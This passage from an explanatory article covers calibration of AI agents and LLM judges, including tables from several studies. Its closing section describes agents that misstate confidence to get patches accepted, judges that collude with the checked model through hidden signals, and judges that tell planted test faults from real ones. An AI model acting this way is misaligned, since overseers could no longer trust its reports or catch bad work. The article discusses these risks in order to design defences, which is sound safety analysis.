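The two papers also treat unfinished runs differently. Lin and colleagues count a run that reaches the step limit without finishing as a failure. Raghu and colleagues would ideally estimate whether it would have succeeded with more time, and they count it as a failure only when they have no estimate. This choice affects which probability an agent should state. If the Open Library agent needs ten more steps than it has, it should give a low probability of finishing within the limit but may give a high one of finishing eventually.

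Leaving unfinished runs out of a test is worse. In a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 runs that Raghu and colleagues analysed reached the step limit. These runs were three times as long as the others, which suggests that their tasks were harder, but the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. A test of only the finished runs would have missed this.

### Judges that know when to ask for help

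The copy of the model that reviewed the Open Library patch acted as a judge, a model that rates another model's output. Developers use judges because people can't read everything that models write. A judge is often smaller and cheaper than the model it checks, so some of the work will be too hard for it to assess. It should pass that work to a better reviewer, which it can do well only if it can estimate how likely its verdict is to be wrong.

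Whether a patch is correct may be unknown, so the judge has to be calibrated against the most reliable verdict available. This might come from several experienced engineers who have time to run the code. Once the judge is calibrated, the engineers can spend their limited time on the patches to which it assigns intermediate probabilities. A judge calibrated against a hurried reviewer would assign a high probability of being correct to patches with mistakes that hurried reviewers usually miss.

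*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of division of work at Google DeepMind. A judge model searched the web to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. It was sampled up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of samples that gave the same verdict. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy, all 1,918 | Accuracy, the 280 least confident |
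|---|---|---|
| Judge | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Judge, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Sending the 280 sentences to people corrected about 30 verdicts overall. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. There was a gain only because people did better than the judge on the sentences where it was unsure.

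Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters saw the judge's search results and evidence. Showing them its verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping.

Asking for help too often also causes problems. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studied a judge that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. On 125 difficult actions, the judge could catch every dangerous one only by also flagging almost every safe one. In a simulation with a reviewer who gets tired, the safest policy was to send the reviewer only some of the actions.

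### Are judges calibrated?

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of six judge models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, that chose the better of two responses. The table gives the lowest and highest ECE among the six for stated confidence, agreement among ten verdicts, and a probe on the judge's internal activations.

| Test | Stated confidence | Ten verdicts | Probe |
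|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (PPE) | 0.07–0.21 | 0.13–0.26 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Human preference (PPE) | 0.12–0.20 | 0.07–0.31 | 0.04–0.09 |
| JudgeBench | 0.11–0.26 | 0.12–0.28 | 0.05–0.14 |
| RewardBench | 0.01–0.08 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.07–0.19 |

Stated confidence did well only on RewardBench, an easier test that hides overconfidence. The probes, trained on the two PPE sets, generalized well to JudgeBench but were too cautious on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues argue that this caution could be useful where wrong approvals have serious consequences.

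Other studies also found overconfident judges. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' confidence greatly exceeded their accuracy, and proposes combining several judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system that accepts confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger model. When judging prose without a reference answer, every language model tested had accuracy close to chance but was still confident. A system that relies on such confidence would accept bad verdicts instead of sending them to the stronger model.

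*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes confidence thresholds, set on graded examples, that with high probability keep a judge's rate of disagreement with people below a chosen limit. The guarantee covers only agreement with human labels, which can be wrong.

### When the graders disagree or make mistakes

A proper scoring rule trains a model to predict the labels it is given, even if they are wrong. Suppose engineers glance at 100 patches like the one for Open Library and approve 80, but only 30 work. A judge that is trained on these approvals and can't tell the patches apart will learn to give each one an 80% probability of being correct. This is calibrated to the approvals but 50 percentage points higher than the share of patches that work.

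Random mistakes are easier to correct. If a grader gives the wrong label with probability $e$, whatever the patch, then a patch with probability $p$ of working gets a positive label with probability

$$r = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

Individual raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were wrong about a quarter of the time. With an error rate of $e = 0.25$, a patch that is 95% likely to work gets a positive label only 72.5% of the time, and a judge trained on those labels would learn to predict 72.5%. If $e$ is known, the formula $p = (r-e)/(1-2e)$ recovers the 95% from the positive-label rate $r$. But the formula assumes that mistakes are random, and real ones rarely are. Jain and colleagues' raters did worse on the sentences that were also hard for the judge, and the formula can't remove an error that most graders share. Better labels can reduce such errors, and showing raters the evidence is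 one tested way to get better labels, at least for fact-checking.

Some questions have no single right label. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, language models played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and labelled the same 125 actions in each role. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Real people might agree more or less.

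When graders disagree, a judge model can predict how they will split. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the judge's uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from real disagreement among experts, and an epistemic part, which comes from the judge's limited information about their views and is the only part that more labels reduce.

His method treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to a number of labels already collected. Suppose a judge predicts that 80% of engineers would approve a patch, and past data show that its predictions are as informative as five labels. If three of ten engineers then approve, the new estimate is (5 × 0.8 + 3)/(5 + 10), or 47%. This estimate rests on the equivalent of 15 labels, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement among the engineers. If the judge alone had predicted 47%, there would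 be much more to learn by asking engineers.

Lail tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs were sent for another label, choosing them by what the judge didn't know removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels worked about as well. The judge was roughly equally familiar with all the pairs, so the test couldn't show whether the method identifies unfamiliar ones.

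In a test with biased three-sided dice, the same model's stated confidence did not indicate how accurate its predictions were. Its confidence averaged 91% when its description of a die contained no information about the bias and its predictions were poor, but only 15% when the description contained nearly all the information and its predictions were almost perfect.

### When a model has a reason to misreport

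Proper scoring rules make honesty the best strategy only if the model has no goal besides its score. Suppose a coding agent gives its patch a 60% chance of working, and a company automatically accepts patches rated at least 90%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%. If getting the patch accepted is worth more than 0.09 to the agent on the same scale, it does better by lying. Training that also rewards accepted patches could give an agent this motive, as could a goal that its developers never intended.

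Calibration statistics are poor at detecting rare lies. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 patches a 95% chance of working, and 950 of them work. It then gives the same 95% to ten more patches that it knows are faulty. The share of patches that work falls only from 95% to 94.1%. A random check of a tenth of the patches would find about six faulty ones, of which only one would be a lie, and nothing would distinguish it from the five honest mistakes.

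*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raised the possibility that calibrated safety reports are fundamentally harder to get from a system that can plan to deceive its assessors. It suggested using other transparency techniques to look for signs of such planning. A probe is one way to avoid relying on the model's own words, but the probe's accuracy on honest mistakes doesn't show that it would detect a lie.

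A judge could also cooperate with the model it is meant to check by not reporting bad work. Developers can reduce this risk by using a judge that is either an older model they already trust or one too weak to coordinate. They can also reword the work and remove irrelevant details before the judge sees it, which makes it harder for the other model to pass the judge a hidden signal.

A tester could also plant known faults. They could take a working version of the Open Library patch, delete the line that puts the identifier in the results, and see whether the judge objects. This test is hard for a dishonest judge to pass, because a judge that reliably lets bad work through has to stay silent about nearly every fault. But a judge that can tell planted faults from real ones could report the planted ones and ignore the real ones.

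The experiments on agents and judges provide little evidence about these defences. Kaddour and colleagues' bug hunt and Radharapu and colleagues' probes reduced overconfidence in models that nobody had given a reason to mislead. Lail says his method has no defence against a judge that manipulates the signals the method uses to decide how far to trust that judge. Researchers in AI control do test safeguards, such as audits by a weaker, trusted model, on the assumption that a model is trying to defeat them. But those tests measure whether harmful work gets through, and a safeguard can stop harmful work even if the model's stated confidence is false.
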